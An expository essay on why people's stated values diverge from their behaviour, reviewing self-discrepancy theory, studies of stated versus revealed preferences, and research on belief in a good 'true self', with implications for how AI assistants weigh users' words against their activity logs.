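# Ideal Self, Actual Self and the Belief in a Good True Self: What Value Reports Describe and What an AI Should Serve

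## The gap between what people say they value and what they do

People's behavior often does not match the values they say they hold. Economists treat the mismatch as a difference between stated and revealed preferences, and survey researchers treat it as an error in their data. Some psychologists and sociologists trace part of it to the difference between who someone is and who they hope to be. The mismatch now matters to designers of AI systems too, because an assistant or a recommender system (software that chooses which videos, articles or products to show someone) can learn about its user from what the user says, what the user does, or both.

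Suppose a man tells his AI assistant that he values being an attentive father and reading long books. The assistant can also see his device activity logs, which show late-night work and hours of short videos. His remark is a value self-report, a statement someone makes in a survey, interview or conversation about what matters to them. It is hard to say what the remark reports, even though nothing in it is obviously false.

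### Four readings of his statement

1. It is an accurate report. He is an attentive father and he does read, and the logs miss it, because no device records breakfast with his children or the paperback by his bed.
2. It is an attempt to look good. He knows that he is distracted at home and hardly reads, and he would like his listener to think otherwise.
3. It is a sincere mistake about himself. He believes that he spends his evenings with his children and his books, and he is wrong.
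4. It is a description of the man he is trying to be. He knows about the videos, or would admit to them at once, and he is naming the standard he holds himself to.

What people say they value often matches what they do. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the news categories that 698 readers listed as their interests with the categories they clicked on. For 77 percent of them, the category they read most was on their list. Randomly shuffling the lists still produced a match for about 62 percent, so the lists were informative, but less so than the 77 percent figure suggests. On average, only 23 percent of the categories that appeared in either a reader's stated interests or top clicks appeared in both. Most readers named their main interest but left out much of what else they read, and the father may be doing the same.

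Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that look good to others or to oneself, covers both trying to look good and being mistaken. *A comparison of self-report, systematic observation and third-party judgments of church attendance*, a study of a Fijian village, distinguishes people who believe their own inaccurate reports from people who consciously present themselves in a better light. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán use the standard terms, self-deception and impression management. They add that people may feel less pressure to impress an AI than another human, though nobody yet knows whether they do. If they do, the father has little motive to show off to his assistant but as much motive as ever to flatter himself.

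The case for taking such statements as aspirations comes from a puzzle in survey research. If people exaggerate their good behavior to impress an interviewer, they should exaggerate less when there is no interviewer. Reports of discreditable behavior roughly fit this explanation, since people admit to more drug use on a form than face to face. But *Lies, Damned Lies, and Survey Self-Reports?* (Brenner and DeLamater, 2016) points to earlier comparisons in which people filling in questionnaires on their own still reported about twice as much exercise and churchgoing as records and diary-like measures showed.

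Brenner and DeLamater suggest that people overreport behavior because they hear a question about what they did as a question about who they are. "How often did you exercise last week?" becomes something like "Are you a person who exercises?" Ticking a box is easier than going to the gym, which takes an hour and a membership fee, so the survey gives respondents an easy way to be the person they want to be. On their account, the overreporting comes from the ideal self and need not be deliberate.

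People who describe how they hope to act can give the same survey answers as people who are sincerely mistaken about how they do act. One way to distinguish the two groups is to show people records of their behavior. Those who were mistaken should be surprised, while those who were describing an aspiration should recognize the behavior with some discomfort.

In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026) used software to score the communication styles of 20 employees of one organization from their workplace messages and meeting transcripts. The employees then compared these scores with their self-ratings, trait by trait, and read the excerpts behind them. In 411 such reviews, they adopted the software's score 31 times, compromised 42 times and kept their own rating 142 times. Most of the remaining reviews were plain agreement. Some participants had rated themselves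 against an implicit "ideal self," which the workplace record could not contain. Evidence sometimes changes how people rate themselves, but someone who keeps their rating after seeing the excerpts may still be mistaken, or may be right about something the record leaves out.

### Why an aspiration is not a lie

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is telling another person something the speaker believes to be false, with the intention that the other person believe it. The statement does not have to be false. Someone who sincerely reports that an enemy has weapons it does not have has said something false without lying, and so has the father who is mistaken about his evenings.

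The father who describes the man he is trying to be also fails to meet the second condition, because he believes what he says. He does hold attentive fatherhood up as a standard, and claiming to value something is different from claiming to do it. "I'm a big reader" is a harder case when the speaker has not finished a book since spring. As a claim about the past six months, it is false. But if he understood the question as one about what kind of person he is, he believes his answer and is not lying, even though his listener may come away with a false picture of how he spends his evenings.

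He can forfeit this defense. If he knows that his listener will take the remark as a report of his habits, and chooses it for that reason, he is misleading even though every word is true. Philosophers call this paltering, and on the standard definition it is deception without lying. If he says that he reads every night, knows that he does not, and wants his listener to believe it, he lies. (The definition has an odd consequence here. It rules out lying to anything the speaker takes not to be a person, robots included, so a man who regards his assistant as mere software could try to fool it and still not count as lying to it.)

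For a developer, the moral label matters less than the information that could be lost. A developer who discards the father's sentence because it misreports his conduct also discards an accurate report of his standard, which may appear nowhere else in the data.

### Preferences and selves

A stated preference is what a person says they want. A revealed preference is what an observer infers the person wants from their choices. An ideal preference is what a person would like to want or choose, rather than what they feel drawn to. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) give the example of a woman who would ideally read even-handed political reporting but is drawn to sensational clickbait. They measured actual and ideal preferences by asking participants about each news article, "How much do you ACTUALLY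 want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?"

People answer both of those questions in words, and a stated preference can be either ideal or actual. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) comes close to equating "stated" with "ideal" and "revealed" with "actual" when it describes stated preferences as tending to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers. They often do, but a person who frankly says he wants to watch another video has stated an actual preference. Which kind someone expresses depends a good deal on how the question is put, and the father was not answering a question that separated the two.

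Reflective endorsement is the approval a person gives, or would give, to a desire or choice after thinking it over with relevant information. The idea owes much to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between wanting something and wanting to want it. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) gives the example of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and wishes she were a painter. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every morning, but she does not endorse that desire. The father may likewise want to watch the next short video without endorsing his desire to watch it.

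People do not always endorse their ideal preferences on reflection. The father might decide that reading long books was his own father's idea of what a serious man does, and that he has nothing against watching videos after a ten-hour day. It is also debatable how much reflection is enough. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) lists the usual requirements (rational reflection, full information, no pressure, enough time). Because these are themselves preferences about how to form preferences, as the paper observes, there is no neutral way to set them.

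The actual self is the set of attributes that a person, or someone else, believes the person has. The ideal self is the set of attributes that a person, or someone else, hopes the person will have. The psychologist E. Tory Higgins also described an "ought self" made up of duties. The true self is the part of a person that people regard as who that person really is, deep down. Experiments find that people tend to see something morally good in it, but the term refers only to what people believe, whether or not such a part exists.

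### What a system learns from words and from clicks

Recommender systems have mostly learned from behavior. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes optimizing for clicks, likes and viewing time as still the standard practice, and cites research showing that it can leave users significantly worse off. Brown reproduces a simplified version of the formula by which a social media platform might score a post:

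Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − penalties

P is the predicted probability that the user will take a given action, and the penalties apply to probable fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait. Every positive term is a prediction of behavior. If the father keeps watching short videos at midnight, their score goes up, and no term measures his preference to have been reading instead.

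According to *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), recommender systems ask people directly what they like mainly at the start, when a new member rates a few items. The paper also reports that people predict their own ratings better than these systems do, which suggests that designers are missing useful information.

An AI assistant is in a different position because its user talks to it. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Google was connecting its Gemini assistant to users' Gmail, photos, search and YouTube history. Google's *Personal Intelligence* page adds preferences from past chats to that list. One system can therefore hold both the father's remark about long books and a record of what he watched instead, and somebody has to decide how much each counts. That decision is explicit in the research system described in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026), which infers people's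 life goals from their computer use. Its instructions tell the model to mark each goal as an ideal, an obligation or a mixture, and to give the user's own notes more weight than anything it has inferred.

The weighting matters because the two sources can lead an assistant to opposite actions. The father has a free hour at ten in the evening. An assistant that went by his words would hold his work messages until morning and open the novel he started in March. One that went by his logs would bring up the unfinished spreadsheet and queue some videos for afterwards.

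Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, observed this kind of conflict among 20 American social media users aged 19 to 24. The participants spent a minute with a mock feed of eight posts, then divided ten coins among eight other posts according to what they would want in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources but engaged with them no more than with unreliable ones. Later they assembled a feed for a fictional user, guided by values they thought should govern it. These feeds resembled an engagement-ranked feed even less than randomly generated feeds did, which suggests that the participants' values conflicted with engagement rather than being unrelated to it. The study cannot show how common the conflict is, since the researchers deliberately left out people who showed no gap, and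 choosing for a fictional user is easier than choosing for oneself.

The logs are also insufficient to establish what a person values, even if they record behavior objectively. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, stresses a problem that AI researchers call degeneracy, which is that many different goals could make the same observed behavior the best choice. The father may work late because he loves his job, because he fears losing it, or because he wants to pay for his children's education, in which case his late nights would be evidence of devotion. Gabriel also notes that behavior reveals preferences only among the options people really face, and by ten o'clock the children are asleep, so the father can't choose to spend time with them. An employee in the workplace study similarly said that the software had correctly described his or her habit of dominating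 conversations, but that directing conversations was part of the job.

The right response therefore depends on which reading is correct. If the father's report is accurate, the assistant should correct the picture it drew from the logs. If he is showing off, it should discount what he said. If he is sincerely mistaken, it should show him how he spends his evenings, and if he is describing an aspiration, it may be right to help him live up to it. The assistant will usually have to act without knowing which one applies. Clatterbuck and colleagues sum up one policy as "do as I say, not as I do," and note that matching actual behavior may better predict what the person would do. They also consider aiming at "deep" preferences, those that would best satisfy a person's deepest values, but set this option aside because deep preferences are the hardest to discover.

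When a person's ideals and conduct conflict, there are four main answers to the question of what an AI system should serve:

- It should serve the ideal, and help the father become the man he hopes to be.
- It should go by conduct, because his choices show what he will give up for what, while his words cost him nothing.
- It should deny that any part of the self is privileged, since the tired man watching videos is as much the father as the man who praises long books.
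- It should treat his words and his conduct alike as evidence, tell him where they disagree, and let him decide.

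## The actual, ideal and ought selves in self-discrepancy theory

All four answers require someone to tell a person's ideals apart from his other beliefs about himself. Higgins (1987), in *Self-Discrepancy*, proposed a systematic way to do that, although he was studying distress and said little about values themselves. Psychologists had long held that people suffer when their beliefs about themselves conflict, but they mostly described the suffering in general terms, as tension or discomfort. Higgins wanted to predict which conflicts make people sad and which make them anxious.

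Higgins combined distinctions from many earlier writers into a single scheme. William James observed in 1890 that people feel disappointed when their success falls short of their aspirations, and Carl Rogers distinguished what others think a person should be from what that person would ideally like to be.

### Six versions of one person

Self-discrepancy theory combines three "domains" of the self (actual, ideal and ought) with two "standpoints" (the person's own and that of a significant other, such as a parent, a spouse or a close friend). This gives six self-representations, which Higgins writes with a slash. "Ideal/own" is the person someone hopes to be, and "ideal/other" is the person he thinks his mother, say, hopes he will be. All six are his own beliefs, so his mother's real hopes matter only through what he thinks they are.

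Actual/own and actual/other make up what psychologists usually call the self-concept, with actual/own as the main part. The other four representations are standards, or "self-guides," and people try to bring their self-concept into line with the ones that matter to them. Not everyone has all four, since some people hold themselves only to ideals and others only to duties. Higgins (1998), in *Promotion and Prevention*, added that ideals work like maximal goals and duties more like minimal ones. For example, a father who wants to be attentive can always be a little more so, while his duty to collect his daughter from school is met once he has done it.

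Higgins expected people to feel differently about falling short of each kind of standard. Someone who fails to live up to an ideal lacks something good he hoped for, which should make him dejected. Someone who fails in a duty expects something bad, such as punishment by others or by his own conscience, which should make him agitated. The standpoint narrows the prediction further, as these examples for the father with the unread books show.

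| Standard | Example | Predicted feelings if he falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal/own | He hopes to be a man who reads long books | Disappointment, dissatisfaction |
| Ideal/other | He believes his mother hoped he would be a scholar | Shame, embarrassment |
| Ought/other | He believes his wife thinks he has a duty to be home for dinner | Fear, feeling threatened, resentment |
| Ought/own | He believes he has a duty to be patient with his children | Guilt, self-contempt |

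A gap hurts only when something sets it off. Higgins distinguished the size of a gap, which determines how strong the distress is, from its accessibility, which is how readily the gap comes to mind and so how likely it is to cause distress. Accessibility depends on how recently and how often the gap has come up before, and on whether it fits the present situation. The father may go for weeks without minding about his books until a friend asks what he is reading. The distinction also explains how someone with both an ideal gap and an ought gap can be gloomy one day and on edge the next.

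People need not be aware of the gaps between their actual, ideal and ought selves. Higgins assumed only that they can list the attributes of each self when asked, and he based his measure on that assumption.

### How the Selves Questionnaire works

The Selves Questionnaire defines the three domains and then gives each self a separate page. On one page, for example, respondents list attributes of "the type of person you think you actually are," and on another, those of the person they would ideally like to be. They write up to 10 attributes per self in their own words, first from their own standpoint and then from those of their father, mother and closest friend. Higgins preferred free answers to a checklist because he thought they were more likely to bring out attributes that matter to the respondent.

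Respondents also rate each attribute from 1 (slightly) to 4 (extremely). A researcher then compares the two lists. If the same attribute, or a synonym, appears on both with ratings no more than one point apart, it is a match. If the ratings differ by two points or more, it is a mismatch, and so is a pair of opposites. The score is the number of mismatches minus the number of matches, so a higher score means a larger gap. Suppose the father gives these answers:

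| Actual self | Ideal self | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patient, 1 | Patient, 4 | Mismatch, because the ratings are three points apart |
| Kind, 3 | Kind, 4 | Match |
| Lazy, 3 | Hardworking, 4 | Mismatch, because the two are opposites |

He has two mismatches and one match, so his score is 2 − 1 = +1.

The result depends on how the lists are scored. In their first study, in 1985, Higgins and his colleagues did not use the ratings, so they would have counted "patient" as a match, and the same answers would have given 1 − 2 = −1. Attributes with no counterpart on the other list don't count. If the father added "well read" to his ideal self and wrote nothing about reading under his actual self, his score would stay at +1, even though reading may be the ideal he cares about most. Higgins reports that many of the attributes his respondents listed had no counterpart.

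### The early evidence

Strauman and Higgins gave undergraduates the questionnaire and waited about two months before measuring their feelings, so that the students would be less likely to fit one set of answers to the other. The gap between actual/own and ideal/own correlated with disappointment and dissatisfaction (r = .38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and the gap between actual/own and ought/other correlated with fear and restlessness (r = .42).

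People with one gap often have the other, so the researchers also calculated partial correlations, which remove the overlap. The ideal gap still predicted disappointment (.30) and was unrelated to fear (−.08). The ought/other gap still predicted fear (.35) and was unrelated to disappointment (.04). Higgins had predicted this pattern, though a partial correlation of .30 accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation left after the overlap is removed. In another sample of 163 students, the ideal gap was associated with depression but not social anxiety, and the ought/other gap with social anxiety but not depression.

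The prediction about guilt failed. When Higgins reanalyzed the 1985 data, only the ought/own gap was uniquely related to guilt, and the relationship was negative (partial r = −.27). Students who fell further short of their own sense of duty reported feeling less guilty. Strauman and Higgins found much the same for anxiety about breaking rules (−.26). Higgins borrowed an explanation from the psychoanalyst Karen Horney, who had suggested that people whose guilt is genuine may avoid expressing it. That may be true, but this kind of explanation could be used to defend the prediction against almost any result, and Higgins acknowledged that more research was needed.

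Correlations cannot show that thinking about a gap causes distress, so Higgins and his colleagues also ran experiments. In one, they chose students who had mainly an ideal gap or mainly an ought gap. Some imagined getting an A in a course, and others imagined getting a D in a course they needed for an important job. The two kinds of student did not differ in mood after imagining the A. After imagining the D, those with an ideal gap felt significantly more dejected than those with an ought gap, who tended to feel more agitated. Students with an ideal gap also wrote more slowly if they had imagined the D rather than the A, as people tend to do when they are sad.

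The researchers next tested accessibility. They recruited students who were high on both gaps or low on both. Half described the person they and their parents hoped they would be, and the other half described the person they and their parents believed they ought to be. Before and after this task, the students rated eight dejected and eight agitated emotions from 0 to 5, so the total for each set could range from 0 to 40.

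| Students' gaps | Standard described | Change in dejection | Change in agitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Ideal | +3.2 | −0.8 |
| High | Ought | +0.9 | +5.1 |
| Low | Ideal | −1.2 | +0.9 |
| Low | Ought | +0.3 | −2.6 |

Students were randomly assigned which standard to describe, so the difference between the two kinds of distress must come from the standard. The experiment does not show that having a gap causes distress, because researchers cannot randomly assign people their gaps. It also does not separate the students' own standards from their parents', because the instructions covered both together.

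Strauman and Higgins then showed that these gaps can affect people even when they aren't thinking about themselves. Students who believed they were in a study of how people perceive others finished sentences such as "A friendly person is ..." as quickly as they could. Some students were given adjectives from their own lists that named standards they fell short of. After those adjectives, students with an ideal gap spoke more briefly than they did after unrelated ones (1.31 seconds against 1.59), and students with an ought gap spoke for longer (2.47 against 1.99). Skin conductance, a measure of arousal, fell in students with an ideal gap and rose in those with an ought gap.

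Moretti and Higgins tested whether the questionnaire merely picks out people who think badly of themselves. They counted the negative attributes that each of 41 students listed under the actual self. With that count held constant, students with larger gaps between their actual and ideal selves still had lower self-esteem (partial correlations of −.45 to −.50). How far people fall short of their own standards seems to matter beyond the number of faults they list.

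Higgins later extended the distinction from feelings to motivation. In an experiment he describes in *Promotion and Prevention*, students read an essay about someone's life and then tried to reproduce it. Those with mainly an ideal gap better remembered good things that happened or failed to happen, such as finding a 20-dollar bill or missing a film. Those with mainly an ought gap better remembered bad things that happened or failed to happen, such as being stuck in the subway or escaping a terrible school day. From such findings he developed the idea of two "regulatory focuses": promotion, which concerns hopes and accomplishments, and prevention, which concerns duties and safety.

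### Whether the distinct effects hold up

Tangney and colleagues (1998), in *Are Shame and Guilt Related to Distinct Self-Discrepancies?*, tested the theory on 229 undergraduates and found no support for its central hypotheses. Students prone to shame had larger gaps of every type, while proneness to guilt was unrelated to any of them. The researchers also failed to reproduce the distinct patterns of the 1985 study. They measured the gaps with both Higgins's questionnaire and simple ratings of adjectives, and got essentially the same results. With both methods, the different gaps correlated very highly with one another, which made it doubtful that they were measuring separate things.

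Higgins (1999), in *When do self-discrepancies have specific relations to emotions?*, replied that the literature as a whole did show the predicted effects, and that the useful question was when they occur. He named four conditions that make them more likely: the gap is large, comes readily to mind, applies to the person's current situation, and is important to that person.

The reply is somewhat persuasive, because size and accessibility were part of the theory from the start. But it also makes the theory harder to refute, since defenders can always say that a researcher who found nothing studied gaps that were too small or unimportant. Each condition can at least be tested separately. Boldero and Francis, for example, found that an ought gap was more closely related to anxiety in people to whom the ought standard mattered more.

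The broadest test is a meta-analysis by Mason, Smith and colleagues (2019), *Self-Discrepancy Theory as a Transdiagnostic Framework*, which statistically pooled the results of 70 studies of self-discrepancy and mental health. One co-author, Timothy Strauman, had run many of the early studies with Higgins, so the team was unlikely to be hostile to the theory. People with larger discrepancies had more psychological symptoms overall (r = .25), including depression (.27) and anxiety (.23). They also had lower self-esteem (−.29) and fewer positive feelings (−.30).

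Higgins's specific predictions had less support. He expected the ideal gap to be more closely related to depression and the ought gap to anxiety, but Mason and colleagues found that the ideal gap was more closely related to both. The differences were small, about .08 for depression and .06 for anxiety, but the one for anxiety was the opposite of what he predicted.

They offer several possible reasons. Participants may not grasp the difference between what they would like to be and what they ought to be. Depression and anxiety also overlap, both in symptoms and in the people who have them, which makes it hard to tie either to a single cause. About 60 percent of the samples were college students, who tend to have milder symptoms than patients.

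Poor measurement is a less convincing excuse. Higgins argued that free lists capture the attributes people care about, which standard lists of adjectives may miss. In the meta-analysis, however, studies with standard lists found stronger relationships with depression and anxiety than studies with free lists. This weakens the claim that free lists are the only proper test, although it doesn't show whether each gap has its own emotion.

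Later studies have mostly found the same pattern. Martin-Garcia, Blanco and Sanchez-Lopez (2024), in *Do we interpret ambiguity and feel according to how we define ourselves?*, had 73 students in Madrid rate 28 adjectives for each of the three selves. The two gaps had similar correlations with depression and anxiety: .51 and .56 for the ideal gap, and .53 and .52 for the ought gap. The researchers contacted the students again a month or two later, before their exams. Students with larger ideal gaps had tended to read ambiguous material more negatively, which helped explain why their anxiety rose but did not explain any rise in depression.

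In *Personal goal facilitation, burnout and work engagement*, Tan and Tang (2026) surveyed 889 working adults and 228 schoolteachers in Singapore. The ideal and ought gaps overlapped substantially, correlating .64 among the workers and .54 among the teachers. The ideal gap more consistently helped explain why people whose jobs served their personal goals were less burned out and more engaged. Among the workers, both gaps were linked mainly to a lack of positive feelings (−.48 for the ideal gap and −.38 for the ought gap) and hardly to negative ones (.10 and .14). This fits Higgins's account of falling short of ideals as missing something good, but not his view that falling short of duties brings fear and tension.

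Some results do favor him. *The differential roles of shame and guilt* (2023) found that shame helped link the ideal gap to depression and guilt helped link the ought gap to anxiety. The path through guilt was weak, however, with an estimated effect of .016 and a confidence interval that began at .001, just above no effect.

The claim that people who fall short of their standards tend to feel worse has held up well. Evidence has not supported a general rule that each gap brings its own emotion, though this may still be true at particular moments. Mason and colleagues pooled only correlations measured at a single point in time, so their result is weak evidence about experiments in which people have just been thinking about one standard. But later experiments have also produced mixed results. Mason and colleagues cite a study of Asian American students in which those with larger ought gaps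 and weaker ties to the dominant culture reported less anxiety after thinking about such gaps.

For serving a person's ideals, the ideal gap matters more than the ought gap, and it is better supported. It is less certain that the ideal gap causes depression, because depression also makes people describe themselves more harshly, which widens the gap. Studies that follow people over time help somewhat. According to *Exploring the transmission mechanism of self discrepancy on perceived academic stress* (2025), Nam and colleagues found that people with a gap between their ideal and real selves had more depression and anxiety 12 months later.

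### Why people keep standards that hurt them

Higgins thought that childhood makes it difficult to close a painful gap by lowering the standard. Children depend on their parents' care, so they learn what their parents hope for and demand, and what happens when they fall short. A child whose parents withdraw when he disappoints them may come to believe that he must meet their ideals to be loved. He then judges himself against those ideals instead of against what he could do last year, and he resists any attempt to change them.

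Strauman and Higgins found some support for this account. They asked students whether they had ever felt unloved because they did not live up to their parents' ideals for them. Students' answers to such questions, combined with their ideal gaps, accounted for 39 percent of the variation on a standard depression scale. But the students were recalling their childhoods as adults, and depressed people may remember their parents as colder than they were.

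A person can reduce the problem by changing his actual self or his view of it, by relaxing the standard, or by avoiding situations that bring the gap to mind. Patients in therapy seem to use more than one of these strategies. Watson, Bryan and Thrash, whose work Mason and colleagues describe, found that their patients' ought gaps shrank as the patients both came closer to their standards and relaxed those standards.

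This complicates the case for reminding people of their ideals. In the experiment on accessibility, describing an ideal made students feel slightly better if they were close to it and worse if they were far from it. An assistant that brings up the father's unfinished novel every night might get him to read, but it would also keep reminding him that he falls short of his ideal. If he has no free evenings until the spring, the reminders would mostly disappoint him.

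### What the theory implies for value reports

The question "What do you value?" does not specify which self it is about. The father could answer "being attentive to my children" because he thinks he is attentive, because he hopes to be, or because he believes he has a duty to be. Higgins asked about each of these selves on a separate page, with a definition at the front. A survey that asks the question only once, or an assistant that picks up a passing remark, has no way to tell which of the three kinds of answer it has received.

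Asking separately about the actual and ideal selves would help to sort out the four readings of the father's statement. If he is describing an aspiration, he should put "attentive" under his ideal self and something like "distracted" under his actual self. If he is sincerely mistaken, right about himself or showing off, he should put "attentive" under both. A second question can therefore identify the aspiring father but cannot tell the other three apart. Asking separately about ideals and duties would probably be less useful, because people's answers about the two overlap so much that a designer might get two versions of the same list.

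The standpoint also matters, because an ideal may be someone else's. When the father says he wants to read long books, he may be repeating what his mother hoped for. The questionnaire can detect this if he recognizes the hope as hers and lists it under her name, but is less likely to if he adopted it as a child and now thinks of it as his own. Higgins's account of childhood implies that this happens often, so the label "own" shows whose hope a person believes it is, not where it came from. Ideals can also conflict. Higgins mentions women who wished for a professional career while someone close to them believed they ought to be housewives and mothers. Van Hook and Higgins found that students with conflicts between their standards reported more distress in general, and especially more confusion about who they were and what they wanted. A system meant to serve such a person's ideals would first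 have to find out which ones she wanted served.

Finally, the actual self is a belief. The Selves Questionnaire doesn't test whether the father is lazy or patient, so a researcher who scores his lists is comparing two of the father's beliefs. A self-discrepancy is therefore different from a gap between words and conduct, which can only be found by comparing what people report with what they do. A complacent man who ignores his children may write "attentive, 4" under both selves and show no discrepancy. A mother who spends every evening with her children may write "neglectful" under her actual self because she once missed a school play. Her score would suggest that she is far from her ideal, even though a record of her evenings would show her apparently living up to it.

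## The belief that people are good deep down

The father with the unread books may admit that he is lazy, distracted and short with his children, and still feel that this is not who he really is. Many people think this way about themselves and, more surprisingly, about others. In *The True Self*, Strohminger, Knobe and Newman give the example of Ebenezer Scrooge. He is a miser for years before becoming generous one Christmas, yet readers tend to conclude that he has discovered his true nature. If they judged him by how he usually behaved, they would think the miser was the real Scrooge.

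Such beliefs matter for value reports because people who think their best qualities are their real ones may describe those qualities when asked what they are like.

### How researchers test the belief

Newman, Bloom and Knobe introduced a test in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014) in which participants read about someone whose behavior has changed. In one story, a man who used to mistreat ethnic minorities now treats them with respect. Other participants read the story with the change reversed. All of them then say whether the change was caused by the man's "true self" (the deepest, most essential aspect of his being), his "surface self" (what he learned from society or others), or neither. They also rate how far he is now being true to the deepest part of himself. Both versions contain the same two behaviors, so any difference in the answers must come from which behavior he ended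 up with.

That first study had only 130 participants and found an effect so large that later researchers suspected it was an overestimate. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (2025), Lee and Feldman registered their methods and analyses in advance and repeated the study with 803 Americans. Each participant read about four changes for the better, four for the worse and four neutral ones, such as switching from one kind of computer to another.

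| Type of change | How true the person is now being to himself (scale up to 9) | How often participants named the true self as the cause (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 6.81 | 2.72 |
| Bad | 5.23 | 2.14 |
| Neutral | 5.74 | 1.46 |

The original finding held up, though the effect was smaller. The type of change explained about 22 percent of the variation in ratings not explained by other factors, compared with 33 percent in 2014. Participants attributed bad changes to the true self more often than neutral ones, probably because starting to mistreat minorities reveals more about a person than buying a different computer. People seem to regard moral traits in general as part of the true self, and good ones more so than bad ones.

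But participants also often attributed bad changes to the true self. In four of the eight stories about a change for the worse, they chose the true self significantly more often than the surface self. They clearly preferred the surface self in only one, which was about alcoholism. In the story closest to the father's situation, 292 participants chose the true self and 111 the surface self when a bad parent became a good one. When a good parent became a bad one, 249 still chose the true self and 131 the surface self. In a story about a boss, participants chose the true self more often when the boss got worse (233 to 152) than when the boss improved (180 to 224). On the nine-point ratings, however, participants attributed good changes to the true self more than bad ones in all eight stories.

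Lee and Feldman also asked about the two selves separately, on scales from 0 to 100. Participants thought that good changes reflected the true self more than bad ones did (68.4 against 54.9). Their ratings for the surface self hardly differed (47.4 and 47.6), so they were not blaming it for bad behavior.

The stories leave out details such as why the person changed. Some participants complained that they could not judge the true self without knowing this, and in real life people usually know something about it. The definition of the surface self may also influence the answers, since it implies that whatever people learn from society lies outside the true self. Participants did not seem to accept that implication, though, as they gave slightly higher true-self ratings to changes they saw as conforming to social norms.

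### Whose idea of good counts

People disagree about which changes are improvements. In a second experiment, which Lee and Feldman also repeated, participants read about four changes that liberals tend to favor and four that conservatives tend to favor. The liberal changes were from denying global warming to supporting the environment, from sexist to egalitarian, from greedy to generous, and from vandalizing abortion clinics to leaving them alone. The conservative changes were from unpatriotic to patriotic, from atheist to religious, from promiscuous to monogamous, and from homosexual to heterosexual. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how much they agreed that something deep within the person had always been calling for the change and that the true self had then emerged.

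| Participants | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals (414) | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives (218) | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Everyone read the same eight stories, so the disagreement between liberals and conservatives must come from the participants themselves. Participants saw the true self emerging when someone in a story moved toward the participants' own values. The disagreement was larger among people with stronger political views. Extreme conservatives rated the conservative changes 7.03 on average, and extreme liberals rated them 4.34. The two sides disagreed much less about the liberal changes, perhaps because few conservatives object to generosity.

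Liberals and conservatives also hold different beliefs about facts. A liberal who doubts that anyone's sexual orientation changes will doubt that a man's heterosexual true self has emerged, whatever his moral views. That might explain part of the gap on one story, but no similar factual disagreement is obvious for patriotism or greed. The original effect accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation, while Lee and Feldman's accounted for 35 percent. They do not establish why theirs was so much larger, so the true size of the effect is uncertain, though it was in the same direction in both studies.

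Newman and colleagues also described a man who believes that homosexuality is wrong but wants to sleep with other men. Liberals tended to see his desire as part of his true self, while conservatives tended to see his belief that way. *Nina Strohminger's response* concludes that people identify the true self with whichever they approve of, whether that is a person's immediate desires or his considered view of those desires.

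This makes the true self a poor basis for choosing between the father's ideals and his conduct. His wife might say that the real man is the one who puts his work away and reads to the children, while a colleague who admires ambition might say it is the one still at his desk at eleven. A developer who promised to serve the father's true self would first have to decide whose judgment of it to use, and would probably find that it shared the developer's own values.

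### How far the belief reaches

In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues tested whether people who think badly of others still believe in their hidden goodness. They gave 280 Americans a misanthropy scale, with statements such as "If you do not watch yourself, people will take advantage of you." Participants also read six of the stories about people who change. Some said whether the person was likely to go back to his old behavior, and others said how true he was now being to himself.

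Misanthropes were more likely to expect a reformed man to relapse, but no less likely to see his reform as true to himself. Even the most misanthropic participants, of whom there were only about 40, gave average ratings of 5.92 when someone improved and 4.10 when someone got worse. They apparently think that most people will behave badly and will act against their true selves when they do.

The phrase "true self" might have suggested goodness to participants, so the researchers ran another experiment that avoided the phrase. In one version, an assassin resolves to quit but kills someone for money the next day. In another, he resolves to go on killing, but the next day he gives in to the feeling that it is wrong and looks for peaceful work. Both men act against their own decisions, but people usually see more weakness of will in the man who goes back to killing. Earlier research traced this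 difference to a belief that his true self wanted to stop. Misanthropes also judged the man who went back to killing as more weak-willed.

De Freitas and colleagues then gave the original test to Americans and to university students in Colombia, Singapore and Russia. They chose the latter three countries because people there tend to describe themselves more through their relationships and less through private traits than Americans do, and a sentence-completion task confirmed this in their participants. In all four countries, people attributed good changes to the true self more often than bad ones, and the gap did not differ significantly between countries.

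Participants did differ in how often they appealed to the true self. On average, Americans named it as the cause of 2.51 good changes out of 4, compared with 1.68 for Colombians and 1.77 for Singaporeans. Like the Americans, the students in Bogotá and Singapore linked the true self more with good changes than with bad ones, but they were less inclined to use it to explain behavior. The researchers also discarded 40 percent of the Singaporean sample for failing an attention check, and students may not think like their rural compatriots. Strohminger concedes the last point and says that she and her co-authors never claimed the belief was universal, only that it holds across large differences in how people think about the self.

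In related experiments, participants judged which changes would make someone a different person. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The Essential Moral Self*, compared changes to perception, memory, preferences, personality and morality, and found that participants thought moral changes altered identity most. Wong and Feldman later replicated the result. Strohminger and colleagues describe other research in which Hindu Indians and Buddhist Tibetans also considered moral features most central to a person, even though the Tibetans explicitly denied that there is a self.

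The same judgments appear in families coping with dementia. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) compared people whose relatives had frontotemporal dementia, which mainly damages moral capacities, with people whose relatives had Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement. The families dealing with frontotemporal dementia saw the greatest change in who their relatives were deep down. Memory loss had surprisingly little effect on these judgments. This is stronger evidence than people's responses to stories about strangers, because these respondents had known the patients for years.

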